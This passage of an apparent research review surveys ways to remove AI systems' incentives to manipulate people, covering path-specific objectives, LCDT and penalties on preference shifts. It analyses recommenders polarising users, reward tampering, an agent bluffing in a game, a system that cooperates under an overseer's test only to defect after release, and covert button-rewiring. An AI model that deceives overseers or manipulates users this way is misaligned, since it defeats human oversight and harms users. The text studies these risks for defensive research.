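They consider the policy baseline the most principled. The estimates don't have to be accurate to remove the incentive, as long as they don't depend on anything the current action affects. But if an estimate is inaccurate, the system serves preferences the person doesn't have.

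All three also require the designer to draw the causal graph, observe the person's preferences at least in part, and decide which parts of the world count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call the last of these a complicated ethical decision.

An estimate can also ignore too much. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) formalized a one-step version of the idea, building on a suggestion by Chris Olah. In an example from the comments, a machine sees a coin toss and then makes a paperclip or a staple. Someone later presses a button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips earn a reward if the button is pressed and staples if it isn't, so the machine should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But a machine that ignores its effect through the button draws the button's state from an imagined world with a fresh toss. It therefore disregards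 the toss it saw and always makes the product with the higher expected reward.

The policy and state baselines should avoid this mistake, because both start from what the system currently observes. A recommender that sees a reader join a political party could still predict that she will click on more political news.

### The agent and the person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives, and it earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

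The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for 10 points. An agent with a fixed-state objective scores every plan as if the person stayed where they are now, so barging and then taking the short path scores 0, and the agent takes the long path for 1 point. If the person has already fallen into the river by accident, the short path scores 10 and the agent takes it.

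The researchers also judged the results by a corrected reward that subtracts 11 points for barging. In a case this simple, a designer could have trained on that reward directly.

| Agent | Behavior | Ordinary reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, with 10% random actions | Takes the long path unless it barges by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

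The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person into the river at random and then takes the short path, which gives a corrected reward of 10 − 11 = −1. Taking the long path after such an accident would give 1 − 11 = −10. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers would want this flexibility in many cases.

Holding the delicate state at its current value is less attractive when that state is a person's preferences. Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy content but would come to love it after one exposure. If the score uses his current preferences, the content scores −100 each time, so the recommender doesn't show it to him. But if a random recommendation exposes him to it, the score will then use his new preferences, and the recommender will keep showing it to him. Using preferences recorded on the first day would prevent this, but the recommender would then also ignore any interest he developed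 on his own.

### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

The second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues used a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users, and a small neural network picks an article type for each and earns 1 point per click. Users who click become more loyal, so the simulation draws them more often. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever they see.

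Several networks train in parallel for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This selection rewards long-term influence, since a network scores better once its users become more predictable. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a recommender may win loyalty through good service but should not try to change people's tastes. They then based the selection on a path-specific score.

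The experiments tested all three estimates of the default course of users' preferences. The policy baseline simulated random recommendations, the state baseline made each user's favorite topic slightly more of a favorite at every step, and the fixed state used the users' initial preferences. Over 100 random seeds, all three reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy, context swapping, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

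Preferences still drifted, however, because they are unstable in this simulation and even random recommendations change them somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows people the same topics more often, and removing its incentive to change preferences does not remove this effect.

The small downside is specific to the simulation, which records every user's preferences exactly and can replay how they would change under another policy. A real platform would have to estimate both the preferences and how they would change. The researchers had no corrected reward because they did not know which changes in preference would be desirable. They could measure how much preferences changed but not whether people were worse off.

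Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, note that path-specific objectives therefore don't help against echo chambers. But they see an advantage over penalizing influence. A system penalized for influence tries to keep people's preferences close to the baseline, so it may discourage a new interest, whereas a system with a path-specific objective has no reason to encourage or prevent it.

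### Correlation between preferences and reward

A recommender trained this way can still push people consistently in one direction, as Derek's assistant pushed him toward poetry. Suppose a reader with her current views would click on an inflammatory article with probability 0.6 and on any other article with probability 0.4, and that the inflammatory one would make her views more extreme. The path-specific score excludes the later clicks that her new views would bring, but the inflammatory article still scores higher. Farquhar and colleagues call such results incentivized side effects and leave them to future work.

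Armstrong and Gorman (2021) identify another problem, which occurs when a system learns to predict reward from variables correlated with preferences. In their mobile game, the system could use the newcomer's skill with the mace as a proxy for the newcomer's ranking of the weapons, so holding the ranking fixed was useless.

The method works in another version of the game, where the expert carries either a plain sword or a flashy, expensive one. The newcomer learns the same skill from both matches, so the flashy sword sells better after one of them only because of the ranking. Holding the ranking fixed then removes the incentive to arrange that match. Unlike in the mace version, skill here carries no information about the ranking. Real preferences are usually closer to the mace version, since what people read changes their knowledge, mood and habits along with their tastes.

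More data would help only if it included players who had learned to use a mace without changing their ranking. Such players may be rare and unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. A system that learned from this one player would use what it learned to choose opponents for everyone.

In the comments, a researcher who helped develop the concept of control incentives agreed that a system can influence something without having an incentive to. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater than that, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the ranking. His reply is convincing for learned systems, because the diagram describes the score the designer intended, but training follows the score the learned model actually calculates.

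Another commenter proposed holding the newcomer's skill fixed as well. This blocks one indirect path, but each variable the designer holds fixed makes the system less able to do its job. The commenter pointed out that if the aim is to weaken the system that much, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

### Frozen preference models and counterfactual reward functions

Like decoupled approval, the frozen preference model of Everitt and colleagues is a special case of this scheme. It uses the fixed-state estimate. A recommender rewarded for the clicks this model predicts still has an incentive to increase them by finding articles the user would like.

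Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show the kind of strategy a frozen model should make pointless. They trained a recommender on five simulated users, with 30 political articles per session. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on others with probability 0.1. Seeing right-wing articles makes this user more partisan, which can raise the probability of clicking on left-wing articles to 0.75. The recommender learned to show left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for a while, despite the poor click rate, then switch to left-wing articles once the users were more polarized. Each right-wing article initially loses 0.3 expected clicks, while each later left-wing article can gain up to 0.35. If the score always used the user's initial preferences, it would include the early loss but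 not the later gain.

Kasirzadeh and Evans did not test this remedy and doubt that it would be easy to use. A user might become interested in politics on their own and start clicking on the few political articles that appear, but a recommender with an outdated model would keep showing very few. To update the model safely, a designer would have to distinguish natural changes in preference from those the recommender caused.

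A counterfactual reward function corresponds to the policy baseline. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that maximizes the reward function its user would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In one example, the agent can collect rocks or diamonds, and the user can change which one earns reward. The safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it collects diamonds, and it gains nothing by getting the user to choose rocks instead.

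Unlike a system with a frozen model, this agent can prepare for changes the user is likely to make. But it may ignore a real instruction if it predicts the user would not have given that instruction under the safe policy. It also still has an incentive to learn what the user would have chosen, which might lead it to interrogate the user by force.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function it learns depends only on the environment and not on the agent's actions. An agent that can push the process toward a reward function it prefers may even choose a policy that is certain to get less reward than another policy would, under every reward function it is considering.

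Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that counterfactual reward functions don't carry over to recommenders. The argument that these functions are safe depends on the user's true preferences not affecting the states the system later observes. But a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on those preferences. Of the remedies they consider, only the frozen model could therefore apply in principle.

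### Losing helpful influence

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence people helpfully as well as the incentive to manipulate them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows this in two small games with a single time step each.

In one game, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the move but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only a weak player. The player earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for the move that suits its strength, which is defending when strong and retreating when weak. If the player always defends, the opponent never attacks, and the player earns 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 points on average. An honest player, which retreats when weak and is then attacked, earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so ordinary training teaches the player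 to bluff. The path-specific objective ignores the player's effect on the opponent's decision. Only the point for the suitable move remains, so the player learns to be honest.

In the other game, the player sees a number and earns points when a second player bets on it correctly. One time in ten, the first player would earn more if the second bet on a particular wrong number. The first player can earn points only by influencing the bet. With that path removed, every policy scores the same, so the player learns nothing, not even to report the number truthfully.

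Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which rejects any candidate policy that fails a test for deception. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. However, it needs a safe policy to start from, and their test checks every possible situation, which may be impractical outside such small games.

A tutoring program is much like the player in the second game, because its purpose is to change what people believe. If its designer treated beliefs as robust and only preferences as delicate, the program would have an incentive to mislead students whenever a false belief led to higher reward.

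More recent work on language models tries to separate legitimate influence from pressure. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) studies models that change their answers or exaggerate their confidence when a user pushes them. Its method ties the model's answer to the one it would give without the pressure, while still allowing it to respond to real evidence. The benchmark labels the same user disagreement as evidence or pressure depending only on how reliable the source is said to be. A recommender would instead need to protect its users' preferences from its own influence, and no benchmark labels which influences on preferences are legitimate.

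## Planners that assume they cannot influence people

A path-specific objective changes the score that a system learns from. A designer can make a similar change later, when a trained system compares its options. The planner predicts what people will do and holds that prediction fixed for every action it considers, so it can plan around people, but no action scores higher for influencing them.

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose a strict version of this approach. They want to rule out deception but doubt that anyone can define it precisely enough to forbid it, so they forbid the broader practice of choosing an action for its effect on anyone else's decisions. The proposal is theoretical, and they check it against small decision problems rather than trained systems.

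### Cutting the links to other decisions

Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action whose expected consequences are best according to a causal model. LCDT ("Lonely CDT") does the same, but first deletes the last arrow on every path in the model from the planner's decision to another agent's decision. It treats the planner's own later decisions as those of another agent.

Let $a$ be the planner's action, $h$ the decisions of other people, and $U$ the planner's score. The two theories then maximize

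$$\text{CDT: } \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,U(a,h) \qquad \text{LCDT: } \sum_h \bar P(h)\,U(a,h), \quad \text{where } \bar P(h) = \sum_{a'} \pi_0(a')\,P(h \mid a').$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a fixed guess about what the planner will do. The people in the altered model respond to that guess and not to the action the planner is considering.

The cut applies only while the planner is deciding. The rest of the time, the planner can learn an accurate model of how people respond to it and use that model for inference. Unlike myopic training, LCDT lets the planner look any distance ahead, as long as nobody else's decision lies between the action and the result.

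### An overseer who decides on release

Suppose a system has a goal its developers would reject. In a test, it can either cooperate or defect by openly pursuing that goal. An overseer sees the choice and releases the system only if it cooperated. Defecting earns 1 point in the test and 4 points after release. This example simplifies a problem from Shimi and Hubinger but keeps the same payoffs.

In the diagram, the test action affects the points earned in the test directly and the points earned after release through the overseer's decision. An ordinary planner counts both effects, so cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 0 = 1. The system therefore behaves well until its release.

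LCDT deletes the arrow from the test action to the overseer's decision. If the fixed guess is that the system cooperates half the time, the planner assigns release a probability of 0.5 whatever it does. In this example, it also predicts that it will defect after release.

| Choice in the test | Score before the cut | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |

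A different guess would change both scores in the last column by the same amount, so defecting always scores 1 point more. The system therefore reveals its goal during the test, where the developers can correct it. In the comments on the post, Hubinger says LCDT is meant to ensure that a system that would misbehave after release also misbehaves in training.

In another problem, the system earns points in each round for matching a person's action. If it fails to match in every round before the last, the person copies it in the last round, which guarantees a match there. The payoffs make this worthwhile, so an ordinary causal planner fails on purpose. An LCDT planner does not expect its failures to affect the person, so it matches the person from the start.

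### What the planner can no longer do

Shimi and Hubinger admit that an LCDT system could not ask someone to open a door, because it would not expect the request to have any effect. It also can't learn from a live overseer's approval in the usual way, because every action scores the same if the approval is a person's decision. It can pursue approval only if a program calculates it directly, for example by comparing the action with the one the overseer wanted.

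An LCDT recommender has no incentive to exploit the reader who clicks impulsively at night, but it also has no incentive to show her things she wants. Her click is a decision, so the recommender would assume that no item makes a click more or less likely. If every click earns the same reward, all schedules score the same. If an unwanted item earns even slightly more per click, the recommender will show it day and night. With plenty of wanted items available, the ordinary click planner would need a larger difference in reward to show the unwanted item, especially by day.

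A planner that assumes it cannot influence people can still use its predictions against them when it doesn't need to change what they do. One commenter describes a soccer robot that shoots from so close that the goalkeeper has to move before seeing the shot. The kick can't affect the goalkeeper's decision, so the planner's assumption is already true, and Shimi agrees that the robot would choose exactly as an ordinary causal planner would.

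Plans with several steps are also a problem, because LCDT cuts the links to the planner's own later decisions. Another commenter points out that the result depends on what the planner expects its later self to do. If it expects to do nothing, it never starts a long task, but if it expects to continue, it can take the first step and rely on its later self for the rest. That restores long-term planning, including the kind that worried Shimi and Hubinger, such as starting a paperclip factory in the expectation that the later self will keep working on it. Shimi calls the loss of planning ability a fair concern for a system meant to solve problems directly.

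Weakening the cut doesn't solve this. Shimi and Hubinger considered a version that lets the planner count effects that pass through one other decision. Even with this small change, the planner again failed on purpose in the imitation problem.

### Burned kites and rewired buttons

Joe Collman argues in the comments that the cut produces contradictory predictions. Suppose someone is flying a kite and can move it left, move it right or gesture angrily, and the planner considers burning the kite. The planner's prediction of the person's decision has to stay the same, so in its model the kite no longer exists and the person is probably still flying it. Almost any action changes somebody's later options, so Collman expects such contradictions to be common.

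Shimi replies that the planner can't encounter the contradiction, because the altered model doesn't contain the information that would reveal it. Hubinger accepts the incoherence, since it exists only while the planner is deciding and doesn't affect what it learns. A third commenter agrees that the model would still produce a score for every action, but warns that the score could be meaningless.

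Bad scores can lead to harm. In Collman's example, a system deletes itself to free up disk space because it predicts that its later self will act the same either way. More generally, such a system would accept any amount of harm that reaches people through their own decisions for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger answers that LCDT is meant to produce a system that never deceives, not one that is already safe, and that developers would see such behavior in training and correct it. Collman agrees that this is LCDT's purpose but doubts that developers could find a system that reliably does the right thing in training.

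He also describes how a planner could thwart people without changing their decisions. If it expects someone to press button B, it can rewire the buttons so that B does what A used to do. LCDT allows this, because the person still presses B. Shimi says the planner would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an observer could catch it. Collman replies that it would have no reason to reveal the rewiring either. If developers train away all the interference they notice, only unnoticed interference will remain. This is a serious objection, because Hubinger's defense depends on developers noticing what goes wrong in training.

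### What counts as an agent

LCDT needs a causal model that labels every agent's decisions. If the planner models a person as a large collection of cells, none of which is an agent, LCDT has no causal links to that person's decisions to cut. One commenter imagines such a planner concluding that it can't influence any agent but has found useful inputs to some "deterministic biological neural nets".

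Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the labels are missing. They suggest that a large language model may learn the concept of an agent anyway, because so much text relies on it. A designer could also train the planner to label agents the way people do. People tend to see agents where there are none, so the planner would apply extra labels, which would make it more cautious. Neither suggestion helps much if a capable planner gains by switching to a description without agents.

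### Using LCDT only for imitation

Because of these costs, Shimi and Hubinger mainly recommend LCDT for systems that simulate something else. Their example is HCH, an idealized arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The system predicts what HCH would do and does the same. It is scored on whether its output matches HCH's, so it doesn't need to influence anyone.

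Ordinary CDT is risky even here, because a system that could modify itself might change its internal model of HCH to something easier to predict, such as a person who always gives the same answer. LCDT removes this incentive because it treats the simulated people's decisions as beyond its influence.

The system would still reproduce any deception in whatever it simulates. Shimi replies that the simulator would add none of its own and would have no reason to hide how the simulation works, so inspecting it should be easier. Collman thinks this mostly moves the problem into the simulation. He also points out that an accurate simulation of a person may contain an agent. The planner would then ignore part of the effect of adjusting its own simulation, and could adjust it badly. Hubinger calls this "a real concern". He suggests simulating people by means that don't involve agents, which might be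 safer, but concedes that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robot engineers have long used planners that hold their predictions of people fixed, usually because this simplifies the calculation. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) reports that once crowded surroundings become complex enough, such a planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

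Trautman and Krause found that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty had much to do with robots freezing in crowds. Suppose people are walking toward a robot that is 70 centimeters wide, with 60 centimeters between them. Each would step aside a little if the robot came forward. A planner that assumes they will keep to their paths finds no gap wide enough, however well it predicts those paths. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise concludes that even perfect individual predictions are not enough without a model of cooperation.

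The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. Let $r$ be the robot's path and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ the paths of the people. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, use a model of the form

$$p(r, h_1, \dots, h_n) \propto \psi(r, h_1, \dots, h_n)\; p(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(h_i),$$

where $\psi$ is small if any two paths come too close at the same moment. Without $\psi$, everyone moves independently. With it, the likeliest outcome is one in which people and robot make room for each other. The robot finds that outcome, takes the first step of its own path in it, and repeats the calculation.

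The researchers tested this at lunchtime in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to travel six meters through the crowd. They completed 488 runs over about three months, comparing several planners with a human operator. At around one person per square meter, their best cooperative planner performed about as well as the operator. A noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a purely reactive one failed above 0.55 people per square meter. An operator stayed within a few meters of the robot on every run, which probably affected how people behaved.

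This planner relies on people's reactions but doesn't search for the reaction that suits it best, because it only follows its own part of the most likely joint outcome. A robot can also avoid some freezing without counting on people to make room. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict where a robot would freeze or get in people's way and steer it around that zone. They report more than 80% less freezing in difficult scenes. But this requires a way around, which a full corridor may not have.

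### Cars that push drivers about

A car that waits for a gap in heavy traffic has the same difficulty. According to Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, the industry's common assumption has been that people are like moving obstacles. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, let the planner count on drivers' reactions instead. The difference between the two approaches is

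$$\text{fixed prediction: } \max_a R_{\text{car}}(a, \hat h) \qquad \text{with reactions: } \max_a R_{\text{car}}(a, h^*(a)), \quad h^*(a) = \arg\max_h R_{\text{driver}}(a, h).$$

The researchers inferred the driver's reward function, $R_{\text{driver}}$, which covers things like staying in lane and avoiding collisions, from recorded driving. They then assumed that the driver acts to maximize this reward, which turned a preference model into a response model with no further data. A model learned for inference is easy to use in optimization here, because anyone who knows what drivers want can predict how they will react to being cut off.

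The car learned to merge in front of a driver to make them slow down. It also blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so the other car would go first. The researchers programmed none of these maneuvers. In their user study, real drivers responded roughly as intended.

By maximizing the car's reward, the planner found both a polite maneuver, backing up to let someone go first, and an impolite one, blocking two lanes. Its calculation did not distinguish coordinating with a driver from pressuring them.

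A planner can also influence people to learn about them. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues later had a car make small moves to find out how attentive or aggressive a driver was, which worked significantly better than just watching (*Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, 2018). *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) extends the idea to robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal their goals. A planner that assumed it could not influence people would never probe them, so it would also learn less about what they want.

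### Cooking with a model of people

The cooperative video game Overcooked offers a cleaner test of whether a human model helps. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for 20 points. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained one kind of agent with copies of itself, a second with a small population of agents, and a third with a model that imitated people. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people. They used roughly half of the games to build this model and the rest to build a separate model that stood in for people in simulated tests.

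They then paired 60 people with the agents, one agent per person. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. These figures exclude games in which people did not try to cooperate, often apparently to test the agent's limits. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

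The self-play agents had no model of people but still influenced them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept going in one direction and collided with their partners until the partners gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow, although it also stuck to the shorter route when carrying a plate.

The human model in this experiment reacted to what the agent did, but it never learned or changed during a game. As Carroll and colleagues note, the agent therefore could not learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt. They see this as a limitation and would like to model learning too. A designer worried about manipulation might keep the limitation as a compromise, so that the planner counts on people's immediate reactions but has no model of lasting changes in them. This compromise would still allow the car to block two lanes.

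A poor model of people can be worse than no model. In simulated tests, a planner that searched ahead using the imitation model got stuck in loops when its partner behaved slightly differently from the model.

Later work complicates the case for human models. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners who followed many different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent outscored pairs that included an expert human player. Varied partners may therefore provide some of the benefit of a human model. But in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with varied but score-maximizing partners ignored a person who wanted to make tomato soup and spoiled it by adding onions. An agent needs some idea of what people want, even if it doesn't need to predict everything they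 do.

### Counting on reactions while limiting the effect

Recent planners mostly account for how people react to the robot and change the planner's objective. *CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that follows a person while carrying a load. The person may walk through a gap too narrow for the robot, then slow down or wait while it goes around. If a planner scores every possible move against the same forecast of the person, it pairs some moves with reactions those moves would not cause.

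CARE predicts how a person will react to each move the robot can make. It departs from the default move only if the predicted result is better on a score that includes letting the person keep walking without interruption. In tests where the robot had to take a detour, CARE had the highest success rate of the methods compared. The response model is fully part of the optimization, and the robot uses it partly to avoid making people wait.

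*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) applies a similar idea to cars. Its planner reduces the risk to all road users, not just to its own car, and can still drive assertively when the risk to others is low. This would discourage dangerous merges but not all unwelcome ones, because a merge can delay or annoy another driver without endangering them.

Holding predictions fixed is still the right choice for people who won't react. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) deals with people who haven't noticed a robot or aren't willing to help avoid a collision. The robot infers from a person's behavior whether they are aware of the danger, and plans accordingly. When people are paying attention, ignoring that they also predict the robot makes both sides less efficient. A car that merges on the assumption that the other driver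 will brake needs a similar check that the driver is aware of the danger.

People also limit a planner's influence by learning. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) found that planners with a fixed model of how people respond soon stop influencing them. After a car has merged in front of the same driver several times, the driver may speed up to block it. The researchers built a planner that also models how people adapt, and tested it with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving in a simulator, over more than 25 interactions. It kept slowing drivers down after the older methods stopped working, and participants found it harder to predict. Sagheb and colleagues want designers to be able to regulate a robot's influence, and warn that uncontrolled influence could make drivers more aggressive. But their planner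 still maximizes the robot's own reward, and its better model of people removes some of the protection that drivers gained by learning.

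## Penalties on the preference shifts a system induces

Sagheb and colleagues built a driving planner that kept influencing people by using a model of how they adapt. A designer can also use such a model to estimate how much a system would change people, and subtract a penalty for that change from the system's score. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate these changes before releasing a new recommender, and train it with a penalty on changes that nobody has judged safe.

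The incentive to change people remains, but the penalty can outweigh it. Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty also discourages drift that the recommender would otherwise cause by accident.

### Learning how preferences move

A recommender's logs contain the lists of items it showed, called slates, and the item each user picked, but not the users' preferences. To infer preferences from picks, Carroll and colleagues assume that they know the choice model. In their experiments, an item $x$ and a user's preferences $u$ are both arrows of length 1. The item's value to the user is $u^\top x$, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The probability of picking the item from slate $s$ is

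$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta\, u^\top x},$$

where $s(x)$ is the share of the slate that consists of such items and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they value.

The rest of the human model comes from data:

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step.
2. The choice model converts that distribution and the next slate into a probability for each item. Training adjusts the network so that the items people actually picked get high probabilities.
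3. To try out a new recommender, the program lets it choose a slate, draws a simulated choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected course of the users' preferences.

The third step produces histories that no earlier recommender produced, so the network has to generalize. Carroll and colleagues expect it to generalize better if the logs come from many different recommenders.

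Earlier recommenders may have influenced the users in the logs. A second network therefore infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, and a third simulates how those preferences would have changed under another recommender.

### Three sets of preferences

The penalty compares the value of the items a user picks under two sets of preferences: the user's current ones, $u_t$, and "safe" ones that the designer trusts more:

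$$D_{\text{safe}} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[u_t^\top x_t - (u_t^{\text{safe}})^\top x_t\big].$$

Carroll and colleagues use two safe versions of a user's preferences. The first is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. Penalizing only departures from these would push the system to keep people as they are, so the second is the user's "natural" preferences, $u_t^{\text{nat}}$. Ideally, these would be the preferences of someone who could see all the content and decide freely what to make of it. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers use the preferences a user would develop with random recommendations. Any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless changes.

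Subtracting the two penalties from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,u_t^\top x_t + \nu_1\, u_0^\top x_t + \nu_2\, (u_t^{\text{nat}})^\top x_t\big].$$

The experiments gave all three terms equal weight, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. This rewards the recommender for items that score well by current, initial and natural preferences together. A change in taste is penalized only if it affects the value of the items the user picks.

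### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with known true preferences, represented as directions on a circle. Users started at around 130° and gradually moved toward preferences that they expected future slates to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80° chose more consistently, and those near 270° chose most consistently, so a recommender could get the most engagement from users at 270°. To a user at 130°, an item at 270° is worth $\cos 140° \approx -0.77$.

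With random recommendations, users tended to drift toward 80°. Long-horizon reinforcement learning drove them to the other side of the circle. The next table shows results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with all preferences calculated from the true dynamics.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Total |
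|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender got no value on average when judged by their initial preferences, and did even worse when judged by their natural preferences. The penalty raised both scores well above zero but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, although a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree. Part of the lost engagement had come from shifting users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. With the penalty, engagement was only about 8% lower than under the unpenalized one-step recommender, which could not plan such shifts.

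The one-step recommender also pushed users toward 270°, though less strongly, so a short horizon protected them less than the penalty did. The penalty also worked better with a long horizon. A one-step recommender doesn't account for how today's slate will change what the user likes later, so it can't plan to avoid the change. MONA, by contrast, relies on a short horizon to protect people.

The totals exaggerate the success somewhat, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the same total the researchers used to judge them. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a recommender trained over a long horizon would score higher by manipulating users, which may not be true of every real platform. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, and their preferences depended on beliefs about future slates but not on beliefs about the world.

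### Training against a learned human model

A company could not train on its users' true dynamics, so it would have to train the recommender on users simulated by the learned human model, which puts that model back into the optimization. Training then favors whatever the model scores highly, even where the score is wrong. If some kind of slate changed people in a way the model failed to predict, the recommender could gain engagement from it without being penalized for the change.

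Carroll and colleagues trained two long-horizon recommenders this way, then scored each one with both the learned model and the true dynamics of the simulated users.

| Recommender trained in the learned model | Scored with | Current | Initial | Natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Learned model | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| No penalty | True dynamics | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
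| With penalty | Learned model | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |
| With penalty | True dynamics | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The learned model estimates more than twice the true total for the unpenalized recommender. The separate scores suggest that this overestimate did not come from the recommender exploiting errors in the model. The recommender maximized only engagement, which the model estimated almost exactly. Most of the error is in the score by natural preferences, which was not used to train the recommender. The model also overrated the unpenalized recommender from the first experiment, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, and that recommender had never trained in the model, so it could not have learned to exploit it.

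A more likely explanation is that the model is inaccurate about people whom a recommender has pushed far from their usual course. That is still a serious problem for a company that wants to use the model as a warning system. Measured by natural preferences, the model gave a positive score to a recommender whose true score was clearly negative. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it understated the difference between their totals by about a third.

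For the penalized recommender, which did train on all three scores, the reported total was slightly too low. The learned model was good enough to train on in this case, and the result came close to the 16.05 achieved by training on the true dynamics. But these recommenders had little opportunity to find errors in the learned model, because they chose among six kinds of slate, used a small network and trained for less than half an hour on a laptop. Half of the logged data also came from a recommender that showed random slates 80% of the time, which made natural preferences easier to learn.

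A wider search would find more errors. Suppose several policies are equally good, and the model's error about each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a designer picks the policy with the highest estimated score, the model will overrate it by about 1.3 on average with 6 candidates, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million. Real errors are not independent, and training is not a random draw, but a wider search still leads to more overrating.

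The recommender can also affect the baseline against which preference shifts are measured. The program estimates a user's initial preferences from choices the user makes during training, and those choices depend on the slates. If the estimation were exact, no slate could shift the estimate in a predictable direction on average. With a learned approximation, a recommender could find slates that make users appear to have wanted the recommended items all along. In the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, an inaccurate estimate of preferences did not compromise the incentive, because the estimate did not depend on the current action.

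The assumed choice model can cause a similar mistake without any optimization. If it treats night clicks as ordinary choices, showing the reader more gossip will score higher under her estimated initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues found that preference estimates stayed fairly accurate when the choice model assumed the wrong levels of consistency, though larger errors made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less well, so a company could often notice the problem. But this check doesn't help when mistakes and real tastes would produce the same clicks.

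### When a penalized signal becomes a target

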